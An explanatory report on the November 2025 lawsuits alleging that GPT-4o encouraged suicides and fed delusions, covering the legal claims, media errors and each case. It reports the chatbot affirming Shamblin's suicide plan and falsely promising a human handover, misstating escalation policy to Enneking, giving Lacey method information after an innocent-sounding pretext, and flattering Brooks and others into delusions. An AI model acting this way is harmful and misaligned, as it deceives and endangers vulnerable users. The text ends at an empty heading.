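# The November 2025 lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o drove users to suicide and delusion

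## What was filed on 6 November 2025 and how it was reported

On 6 November 2025, two American legal groups filed seven civil lawsuits in California state courts against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide after long exchanges with the chatbot. The other three come from living users who say it drew them into delusions. All seven blame GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, and allege that OpenAI designed it to keep people talking and released it without proper testing. A complaint, the document that opens a civil suit, states only what the plaintiff alleges. By December 2026, no ruling on the truth of these allegations had come to light.

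GPT-4o is the OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT during the events in the suits. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and replaced it as the default with ChatGPT 5 in August 2025, according to Courthouse News Service. Much of the case against it concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic" and said that it had rolled the update back, as the lawyers for one plaintiff, Allan Brooks, recount in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). That same month OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's persistent memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation into later ones. In a petition of 14 November 2025, on file with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers said that all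 the deaths and injuries occurred in or after April 2025.

### The lawyers, and the suit that came first

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm with Matthew Bergman as founding attorney, began in 2021 with cases about social media and young people's mental health. The Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain, is a litigation and advocacy organisation based in Washington. In October 2024 the two filed what they describe as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. The defendant was Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and by November 2025 they had six cases pending against it. A third firm, the Lanier Law Firm, joined them in only one of the new suits, over the death of Zane Shamblin.

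OpenAI was already facing a suit over a suicide, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died at 16. The Tech Justice Law Project prepared that case with Edelson PC and had left it by November, but some of the argument carried over to the new suits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quoted the Raines' lawyers as writing that OpenAI could already "identify and stop dangerous conversations". The lawyers added that OpenAI used this ability against people seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for talk of self-harm. Brooks's lawyers make the same comparison with copyright.

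None of the seven people the November suits are about lived in California. Their lawyers sued there because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and Altman lives in the state. The ages and homes below come from the lawyers' press release, and the courts come from the Superior Court's order.

| Person | Age | Home | Plaintiff | Court | Death or survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin | Los Angeles | Death |
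| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | His wife, Kate Fox | Los Angeles | Death |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Herself | Los Angeles | Survivor |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Himself | Los Angeles | Survivor |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | His father, Cedric Lacey | San Francisco | Death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | His mother, Karen Enneking | San Francisco | Death |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Himself | San Francisco | Survivor |

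### What the claims mean

A law journal post, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), describes how plaintiffs in cases like these apply familiar doctrines of tort, the law of civil injury, to harm from conversations with language models.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody can show that it was careless. The plaintiffs allege a defect in OpenAI's design of GPT-4o, as opposed to an error in making one copy of it. In California, they can prove this by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or that the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Tech Justice Law Project pleads both for Brooks, and lists as defects the conflicting directives in the model's programming, the features meant to maximise engagement, and the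 lack of any automatic way to end a conversation that has turned dangerous. These claims depend on a court treating ChatGPT as a product. The lawyers assert that it is one, though they hedge a little by calling GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

A second strict liability claim alleges that OpenAI failed to warn its users. A manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. Brooks says he had no warning that people could become psychologically dependent on the chatbot, and that a warning would have made him more sceptical of its replies.

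The plaintiffs then plead both complaints again as negligence, on nearly the same facts but under a different legal test. Strict liability depends on the condition of the product and its warnings, while negligence depends on whether the company acted as a reasonably careful one would have. The account of a hurried launch, with Altman allegedly overruling staff who wanted more time for testing, therefore matters more to the negligence claims.

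California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The plaintiffs use it to argue that ChatGPT's replies amounted to psychotherapy and that OpenAI had no licence to practise it. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's note on the Shamblin suit, calls this "an unconventional consumer claim". Under this law, Brooks seeks a small sum, the return of his subscription fees, but also far-reaching orders. One would make OpenAI delete models and training data built from conversations with him and other consumers, where it obtained those conversations without proper safeguards.

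The families of the dead bring two further claims. Wrongful death is a civil claim for the family's own losses, while a survival claim covers whatever the dead person could have sued for. The lawyers' petition also lists "wrongful death" among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive. This looks like a copying error, because a later comparison in the same document lists five wrongful death cases, the Raines' and the four new ones.

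### "Assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter"

The two most widely repeated phrases refer to civil claims, although they sound like criminal charges, which only a prosecutor can bring. The plaintiffs are private parties seeking money and court orders, and they have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. A defendant who loses has to pay damages or change the product, but nobody goes to prison.

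The phrases come from two sections of the California Penal Code that the lawyers cite to invoke negligence per se, a civil doctrine. Under this doctrine, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute is meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The statute can be a criminal one, even if the defendant has not been convicted of breaking it.

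Section 401(a) makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. According to the petition on file in the Superior Court of California, all four death suits rely on it, and only the Shamblins add section 192(b), involuntary manslaughter. On its case page, *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Tech Justice Law writes that the manslaughter claim "supports a claim of negligence per se". The survivors' suits cite neither section.

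It is hard to prove that a company acted "deliberately" when its software wrote the messages. According to McGuireWoods' summary, the Shamblins argue that the intent lies in the design, because OpenAI built a chatbot that kept talking with suicidal users when it could have refused or disengaged. Section 192(b) requires less, since it covers unintended killings where the defendant was criminally negligent. IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* quotes Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of the family's lawyers, as saying that if a human being had sent those messages, there would be "a manslaughter investigation at the very least".

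### From the press release to the headlines

In a press release on 6 November, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and its partner said that they had filed seven lawsuits "alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter" and various product liability, consumer protection and negligence claims. This description is accurate for the seven suits taken together, but it does not identify which suit contains which claim.

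The release's headline said that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach", the plaintiffs' phrase for a chatbot that encourages or assists a suicide. The Los Angeles Times (2025) had already quoted the phrase from the Raine suit in August. The release also states some claims more firmly than the court papers do. The Brooks complaint says that, "according to reports", OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, while the release says the lawsuits "show" that OpenAI did so on purpose.

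The Wall Street Journal and CNN reported the suits first, according to Harrison Dupré's article *ChatGPT's Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say*, which the technology site Futurism published the next day. The New York Times published a story on 6 November headlined "Lawsuits Blame ChatGPT for Suicides and Harmful Delusions". The Guardian used the phrase "suicide coach" in its headline.

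Three newsrooms read chats from one of the cases, Shamblin's. *You're not rushing. You're just ready* (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera), published by CNN, draws on nearly 70 pages of chats from the hours before his death and on excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. TechCrunch also saw his logs, according to *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (Silberling, 2025), and CBS News Bay Area obtained a transcript. CNN's reporters found that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged Shamblin but had also occasionally suggested he could change his mind, a detail the press release omits. The Shamblins' complaint already included a transcript of the final exchange. This early coverage had much less information independent of the plaintiffs' lawyers on the other six cases. Futurism was a partial exception, having interviewed Kate Fox several times, before and after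 her husband's death.

Ortutay (2025), in the Associated Press story *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, quoted the Lacey and Brooks complaints directly and sought comment from outside the case, but took the list of claims largely as the news release gave it. The trade magazine Canadian Lawyer repeated AP's version and credited AP. Pakistan's Express Tribune published *OpenAI faces seven lawsuits alleging ChatGPT linked to suicides* (2025), a Turkish agency's story that credited the American broadcaster ABC and counted "six adults and a teen", which is nearly AP's wording. Assunção's story in the New York Daily News did tell readers that it was quoting a news release.

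### Errors in the coverage and in the filings

The most common mistake was to attribute the manslaughter claim to all seven suits. AP wrote that "the lawsuits" allege it. *OpenAI inundated with suits accusing ChatGPT of assisting suicide* (So, 2025) said that seven suits accuse ChatGPT of manslaughter, although ChatGPT is not a defendant. NTD's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuits Alleging ChatGPT Contributed to Suicides, Mental Delusions* (2025) called the claims "charges". The petition contradicts all of this, and so do the lawyers' pages on *Enneking v. OpenAI* and *Lacey v. OpenAI*, which list aid and encouragement of suicide but not manslaughter. Four suits allege assisted suicide.

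Silberling wrote that seven families had sued, but only four had. Irwin, Madden and Brooks are suing for themselves. GigaLaw's *Seven Lawsuits Accuse OpenAI of Driving People Into Delusional States* (2025), which reproduces the opening of a news report from the day of filing, likewise describes "families in the U.S. and Canada" suing over their loved ones. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits* made the opposite mistake. It counted Shamblin and Enneking among the plaintiffs and added that both "have since died", but the plaintiffs are their parents. The distinction matters somewhat because survivors can testify about their own state of mind, while a dead user's family has to rely on the logs and on what they saw.

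CNN reported that the Shamblin suit was filed in San Francisco, but the case number, 25STCV32382, is from Los Angeles County, and the Lanier Law Firm's *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit* names the same court. McGuireWoods named the correct court but wrote that the parents had sued "pro se" (without lawyers), although three firms represented them.

The lawyers' filings also contain mistakes. The petition on file with the Superior Court of California gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in the summary of his case and 26 in a list a few pages later. The press release gives 26, and Hannah Madden is 32, so the first figure probably came from her entry. The petition also dates the Raine suit to both August 2026 and August 2025. Brooks's amended complaint ends with "Plaintiff Allan Madden" requesting judgment, and one paragraph says he lost "her job and apartment", apparently text left over from Madden's complaint.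 That paragraph could mislead readers, because the account of Brooks's own case mentions neither loss. None of these errors affects whether OpenAI is liable.

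## Four deaths and the "suicide coach" claim

The phrase "suicide coach" was in use ten weeks before the November suits. On 26 August 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, Bloomberg Government reported their allegation that ChatGPT had become their son's suicide coach. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which then represented them, wrote in the headline of a release that the chatbot had "coached" him. In September, Fortune (2025) used the phrase in the web address of a story about a Senate hearing where parents testified about chatbots. Alicia Shamblin later used it in remarks about her son's last four hours that IBTimes UK quoted.

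Considerable evidence supported the phrase "suicide coach" in the Raine case. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes court records in which ChatGPT gave Adam Raine information about suicide methods and told him that he did not owe anyone his survival. When he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT advised against it.

The word "coach" combines three kinds of conduct: encouraging a person to die, supplying information that helps him do it, and failing to intervene or bring in someone who could. The messages can show encouragement and information. A failure to refer the person to help is harder to prove, because it also depends on what the software could have done. It also doesn't fit easily under the Penal Code section that all four death suits cite, which covers aiding, advising and encouraging.

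### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died on 25 July 2025, two months after finishing a master's degree at Texas A&M University. His case has the fullest public record of the four, mostly because of reporting by Kuznia and colleagues at CNN.

He first used ChatGPT in October 2023, for a maths problem. A month later he asked it how it was going, and it replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he had talked to his father about finding a therapist, and the chatbot urged him to follow through and praised his father. His parents acknowledge in their complaint that the replies stayed appropriate for several months.

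Zane's parents date the change to late 2024, some months after GPT-4o came out. By December Zane and the chatbot were trading slang, and he had given it a nickname. The following summer he told it that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day. His parents blame the model's use of details from earlier conversations, which they say made it seem like a friend who knew him better than other people did. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in spring 2025, and that same spring it released an update that it later withdrew as too sycophantic. Those two changes may have deepened the attachment, but they came too late to have started it.

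His troubles predated his use of the chatbot. CNN reported that he had had mental health issues at times. On his last night, he told ChatGPT that when he was a teenager, his cat had brought him back from the brink of suicide, which must have been before he started using it. At Thanksgiving 2024, his parents found him overweight, withdrawn and defensive, and attributed this to the poor IT job market. The tone of his chats changed at about the same time, and the timing alone doesn't show which change contributed to the other.

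In June 2025 Zane stopped answering his family. His father could see from the location of Zane's phone that he had not left his flat for days, and when the phone's battery died, his father asked the police to check on him. On 17 June Zane rang his parents in front of the officers and apologised, and that was the last time they spoke. The next day he wondered in a message to ChatGPT how quickly he should answer their texts. "You don't owe them immediacy," it replied. The same month it praised him for keeping his phone on "do not disturb".

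CNN concluded from the logs that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged him to break off contact with his family. The examples it printed are milder. In most of them the chatbot excused his silence, and in one, from 4 July, it offered to help him write a short message to let his family know he was alive. A young man who was already avoiding his parents could easily have taken such replies as permission, which is bad enough, but the chatbot did not tell him in these examples to cut his parents off.

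His last conversation began just before midnight on 24 July. He told the chatbot that he meant to end his life that night and kept it updated as the time approached. It mostly affirmed what he said, and once wrote, "I'm not here to stop you." When he regretted that he would miss his brother's graduation, it told him that this was just timing, not failure. It suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him. It also kept asking how far along he was, until he teased it for trying to hurry him. Occasionally it told him that he could change his mind and that staying alive would not make him weak.

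This is active encouragement on any ordinary reading, despite the few messages to the contrary. Tech Justice Law also alleges that the chatbot gave Shamblin "detailed instructions", but CNN's long account of the same night describes none. Based on what journalists have reported, his case is about encouragement and a failure to stop much more than information.

### The crisis line and the false handover

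ChatGPT had pointed Shamblin towards help before. On 2 June, when he first hinted at suicidal thoughts, it sent a long reply that praised his openness and, far down, encouraged him to call 988, the American suicide and crisis line. In early July, after another such message, it wrote that it was "letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message popped up automatically when a conversation got heavy.

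On the last night, at around four in the morning, ChatGPT repeated the promise of a handover after his second goodbye. According to his parents' suit, ChatGPT does not appear to offer one. The chatbot gave him the number of a crisis line only after he repeated the goodbye, about four and a half hours into the conversation. He sent his last message at 4:11 am, and it replied with praise and a farewell. Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of the family's lawyers, told CNN that it was unclear whether he had called the number but that the timing made it highly unlikely.

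Shamblin had some reason to know that the handover was not real, since the chatbot had told him so three weeks earlier. It may have deceived him less than it would have deceived someone seeing it for the first time. The episode is still damaging for OpenAI, because its software had evidently detected the danger and the conversation continued.

A policy change reported by CNN may partly explain this. OpenAI trained the first versions of ChatGPT, in 2022, to decline questions about self-harm. Its later guidelines told the model to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. The later approach is defensible, because a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, but it depends on the referral arriving in time. The Shamblins want a court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about self-harm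 or suicide, which is closer to the old rule, and to make OpenAI report suicidal users to their emergency contacts.

### Amaurie Lacey

Amaurie Lacey, of Calhoun, Georgia, was 17, the only minor among the four. The most detailed of the lawyers' short accounts of his case is in their joint press release (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). They say he first used ChatGPT for everyday questions and schoolwork, and later told it about his deepening depression and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT replied that he was not broken or hopeless and offered to be "just someone in your corner". The lawyers say it should have urged him to confide in family or friends, or ended the conversation. They mention no diagnosis or treatment from before he used ChatGPT.

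Tech Justice Law also says that he withdrew from other activities and relationships over several weeks. The lawyers quote no message in their summaries that told him to withdraw, so this part of the case is presumably based on what his family saw.

On 1 June 2025 he opened four chats. In the last, which began at 4:18 pm, he asked about a method of suicide. The chatbot answered only after he gave an innocent explanation. It also answered a follow-up question that again suggested a risk of suicide, adding that he could say if he was asking about a specific situation. The lawyers allege that he did make the connection to suicide explicit, and that no alert went out. By their account, he used the information that night. Tech Justice Law gives the date of his death as 2 June.

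None of the messages they quote urges him to die. The allegation is that ChatGPT gave a child dangerous information, and that one sentence of explanation was enough to get past its safeguard. "Coach" is a loose word for that, though the conduct was not necessarily less serious. A jury might well think it worse to give such information to a suicidal 17-year-old than to flatter an adult.

ChatGPT titled this last chat "Joking and Support" and Shamblin's final exchange "Casual Conversation". Neither title seems to describe what the conversation was about.

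Lacey's age also matters to the failure-to-warn claim. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI owed a warning to the parents of minors as well as to users. According to the release, Lacey's family had believed that ChatGPT was helping him. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, as Tuquero notes, nearly four months after he died.

### Joshua Enneking

According to a release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, began using ChatGPT to cope with anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a struggle with his gender identity. This contradicts the lawyers' statement earlier in the release that all seven people started by using it for general help such as schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance.

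Some of the early coverage was misleading. Fortune (2025) reported on 7 November that the suits blame ChatGPT for driving people to suicide and delusion "even when they had no prior mental health issues", but Enneking and Shamblin both had such issues.

His family's lawyers allege all three kinds of conduct. When he asked the chatbot to insult him, it called him a "pathetic excuse for a human being". Tech Justice Law writes that the chatbot affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him detailed practical information in his last weeks. If the excerpts are fair, "suicide coach" describes his case better than any of the other November cases.

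But the alleged failure to alert anyone sets Enneking's case apart. Enneking asked ChatGPT what it would take for its human reviewers to report a chat. It answered that escalation to the authorities was rare and "usually only for imminent plans with specifics". On 3 August he gave it a specific and imminent plan, then reported his progress step by step. The lawyers say he waited for hours and nobody came. They interpret these messages as a cry for help from someone who believed he knew how to get it.

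That reading is an inference about his state of mind, but the sequence of questions and answers makes it plausible. The lawyers do overstate what the chatbot told him. Tech Justice Law writes that it had said a detailed plan would bring police intervention, but the reply they quote includes the qualifiers "rare" and "usually".

They also write that there was no human review system. OpenAI does describe one for users who plan to harm other people, and may notify the police if it finds an imminent risk. But in December 2025, Tuquero quoted the company's website as stating that it does not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. If the same policy was in force on 3 August, OpenAI would not have alerted the police about Enneking however much detail he gave, and what the chatbot told him was false on the most important point.

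Shamblin had also asked whether a human would step in, and the chatbot took back its promise. In the published excerpts, the chatbot never corrected what it told Enneking. His family can therefore argue that he relied on a false statement until his death, which would be harder for the Shamblins to show.

### Joe Ceccanti

Joe Ceccanti was 48, lived in Astoria, Oregon, and worked at a shelter. He was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and had no trouble with it at first, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. He and his wife, Kate Fox, were planning a nature-based sanctuary for people in need, and he used the chatbot for help with the building and the land. Fox told Harrison Dupré that he had no history of psychotic illness, the kind of mental illness most relevant here, though that doesn't rule out other kinds.

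After GPT-4o was released, his conversations turned to philosophy and spirituality. The chatbot answered as a sentient being named SEL, called him "Brother Joseph" and praised his theory of time as "a monumental achievement". The lawyers allege that it convinced him he had broken maths and physics. When he lost his job, he said he was relieved to have more time for ChatGPT. He told it that Fox thought he was being brainwashed, and it reassured him. The lawyers blame it for cutting him off from people, but they also write that his social circle was already shrinking when he began confiding in it. Loneliness may have caused his heavy use as well as resulted from it.

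Fox begged him to stop, and he stopped abruptly. The lawyers say he then went through withdrawal and had a breakdown in which he recognised neither himself nor his wife, and was involuntarily committed. He improved for a while, then went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy. A friend helped him stop using it again. Soon afterwards he had another crisis, and a behavioural health centre assessed him and released him within hours. He died in August 2025. Tech Justice Law's account reads as though he died directly after leaving the centre, but Harrison Dupré reports that he had been missing for about two days.

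On this chronology he had probably stopped using ChatGPT by the time he died, although Fox connects the second breakdown with it too. The lawyers' summaries quote no message to him that encouraged suicide or explained how to do it. "Suicide coach" is the wrong name for what Fox alleges, which is that the chatbot fed delusions that led to his death. The press release allows for this by applying the phrase only to "some cases". The lawyers' petition, on file in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes a claim of aiding suicide, although Tech Justice Law's page on the suit doesn't list one.

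The petition also attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all four of the dead. The term is the lawyers' own, not a recognised diagnosis, and their summaries describe delusions only in Ceccanti's case.

### Who has seen the chats

All seven complaints are public, and Tech Justice Law Project links to them. Most of the full chat logs haven't been published, so for Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti, the quoted messages are ones the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. USA Today covered Enneking's case at length on 24 November 2025, with a headline attributing to his family the claim that ChatGPT helped with his plan.

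Shamblin's last night is the exception, because Kuznia and colleagues at CNN read those chats themselves. They had only excerpts from the months before, so their account of the final hours is much better supported than any general statement about how the chatbot treated his family or how often it referred him to a crisis line.

Ceccanti's case has a different kind of support, because some of what Fox told Harrison Dupré predates Ceccanti's death and the lawsuit. She can testify to how he changed, but her account is not a substitute for the chats.

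The Raine case suggests what excerpts from a user's chats might leave out. OpenAI told Tuquero that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also said in a filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Harmful replies can appear in the same conversation as these referrals and are still harmful, but the count is relevant to the charge that ChatGPT failed to refer users to help. No comparable count is public for the four November deaths.

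Lacey had deleted nearly all of his conversations, so there may never be a full record of them. Unless OpenAI kept copies, his family has little more than the last chat to go on.

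## Three cases of delusion and the claim that GPT-4o was built to flatter

Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden allege that GPT-4o agreed with them until they lost touch with reality, and that OpenAI designed it to behave that way. Brooks's chat record is far fuller than the one Amaurie Lacey left. It runs to more than a million words, and New York Times reporters and a former OpenAI safety researcher have studied it, so outsiders can check much of his story. For Irwin and Madden, the public has mostly the excerpts their lawyers chose.

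### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and recipes. His lawyers write in the amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, that he had no sign or diagnosis of mental illness. The New York Times also reported no such history, in an article DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Futurism, however, mentions a divorce during which he liquidated his recruiting business.

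In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. It gave a correct answer and offered to draw a diagram. He moved on to number theory and physics, and when he said that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within a week of his first questions about his own theories, it urged him to buy a subscription so that they could collaborate "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

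Brooks's theory was that numbers are not static and can "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and told him that it might add a new layer to mathematics. When he wanted proof, ChatGPT said that it had run simulations and that they had worked. It then told him that the theory could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages, and on 13 May it said he had already cracked 1024-bit keys. Brooks kept doubting this. His lawyers say that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that the chatbot reassured him every time.

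It helped him write warnings to the National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, and suggested he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. When nobody answered, it told him the discoveries were too serious for a quick reply and that a security agency was probably watching him. When he told it on 19 May that his brother thought he was manic, it replied, "This isn't delusion. This is discovery."

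Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. He forgot to eat, and his work suffered. He finally described the discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

According to the Times passage quoted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), Gemini received the whole scenario in one message, while ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks over many prompts. That gave Gemini an advantage. A new ChatGPT conversation might have given Brooks the same answer as Gemini, so the episode is better evidence about long chats than about which company had the safer model.

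### Steven Adler's analysis

Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in January 2025, read all of Brooks's chats and published an analysis that October. He ran more than 200 ChatGPT messages from one conversation through OpenAI's own classifiers, automated tools that label traits in text. Brooks's lawyers reproduce the results. The classifiers flagged 83.2% of the messages for over-validation, 85.9% for unwavering agreement, 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique, and 81.8% for constant positivity.

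These are the best measurements for any of the three cases, but they come from a single conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varies between conversations. The lawyers give no comparison with ordinary chats, where an encouraging maths tutor might also trigger the positivity label. Without one, the figures don't show how much worse GPT-4o was with Brooks than with anyone else.

Adler said that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (2025). If that is right, OpenAI could have built a safer design, which would help the plaintiffs show that the design's dangers outweighed its benefits. Adler also recommended prompting users to end long chats and start new ones, which fits with how Gemini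 ended the user's delusion.

### Jacob Irwin

Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, had paid for ChatGPT since March 2024 and used it mostly for code. In April 2025 he began quantum physics research projects with it. By 18 May he was telling his mother that he had found a way to travel faster than light, which he called ChronoDrive. According to his amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc.*, the chatbot praised it as one of the most robust such systems ever proposed. It also helped him plan a "Restoration Protocol" to make his sick grandfather whole again by 2037.

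He sent 467 messages over 18 and 19 May and 1,460 over 21 and 22 May. On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency room, and the Mayo Clinic admitted him for mania and psychosis. He signed himself out within a day and tried to get out of a moving car on the way home. During a later argument he squeezed his mother tightly around the neck. He went back to hospital three times that summer.

His lawyers put the total at 63 days. The stays they list add up to at most 57 days, counting arrival and departure days, so either they left out a stay or the total is wrong. They also give his normal use of ChatGPT as 10 to 20 messages a day in one place and five in another.

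Irwin is autistic, and his lawyers say that he had no earlier psychiatric incidents. But a five-year relationship had ended in December 2024, and a note that ChatGPT saved about him mentions "deep depression" and seeking "mental validation" from AI during the previous six months. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he used ChatGPT only as a tool until April. On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed brief psychotic disorder and wrote that it was "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". None of the lawyers' summaries of the other cases mentions a psychiatrist's written opinion.

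### Hannah Madden

Madden was an account manager at a technology company when she started using ChatGPT for work in 2024. According to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025), by June 2025 she was asking it about spirituality in her free time, and it began to answer as if it were a divine being. It called her "a starseed, a light being, a cosmic traveler", as the Social Media Victims Law Center quotes it, and told her that her real parents were celestial.

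The harm she alleges is largely financial. The chatbot praised her resignation as "divine precision" and advised her to overdraw her bank account. When she worried about money, it wrote, "You're not building debt. You're building alignment." When her family and friends asked the police to check on her, it told her she did not have to let the officers in. She ended up facing bankruptcy and eviction and was involuntarily committed to psychiatric care, according to Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

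Her lawyers say she was previously a "self-sufficient professional". They don't mention her earlier mental health in their public summaries, though they do say that Brooks and Irwin had no history of mental illness. The omission doesn't show that she had one, but OpenAI's lawyers will certainly ask about her history.

### How training can produce flattery

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter users to win their trust and keep them talking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that could produce flattery even if nobody at the company wanted it.

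After a model has learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and the training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. Others, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, measure whether users like it.

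The outcome depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose there are only two, quality and approval, and that approval has weight *w*:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

In an example with invented numbers (OpenAI has not published its own), an honest correction scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight *w* of 0.2 and quality has the rest, the correction scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.58. Raising *w* to 0.6 puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.74 to 0.54. A developer who raises the weight on approval to make a model more pleasant can therefore make it less honest by accident.

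People seem to reward flattery. Brooks's lawyers cite an experiment in which participants who talked to sycophantic models became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel, but rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. The lawyers call this OpenAI's own research, but it appears to be the work of outside academics, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew.

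ChatGPT's memory feature can then tailor the flattery to the user. When Irwin returned to ChatGPT on 26 July, it drew on its saved notes to greet him as "you glorious maniac" and assured him that "we absolutely did it". OpenAI concedes that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. The plaintiffs' lawyers weaken their argument by defining the memory feature as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different phenomenon.

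The offers at the end of replies, such as the diagram of pi, invite another message and so lengthen the chat. The lawyers infer from this that OpenAI put session length ahead of safety. The offers are weak evidence by themselves, because a good teacher would offer a diagram too.

Long conversations carry their own danger because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Once ChatGPT had told Brooks that the simulations worked, its next answer was based partly on that statement. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, makes a related point in an article summarised by Longreads. She says that in long conversations, chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurdity and correcting course.

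### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

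In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

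According to OpenAI, those testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI’s drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says New York Times reporters found that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users in the trial came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

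This difference matters in court. OpenAI says it missed the problem because it had no test for it. The Times reports that the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway for the sake of engagement. The Times's account doesn't go as far as saying OpenAI designed the model to flatter, but it is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege. Internal messages from April 2025 could show which account is right.

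### One week of safety testing

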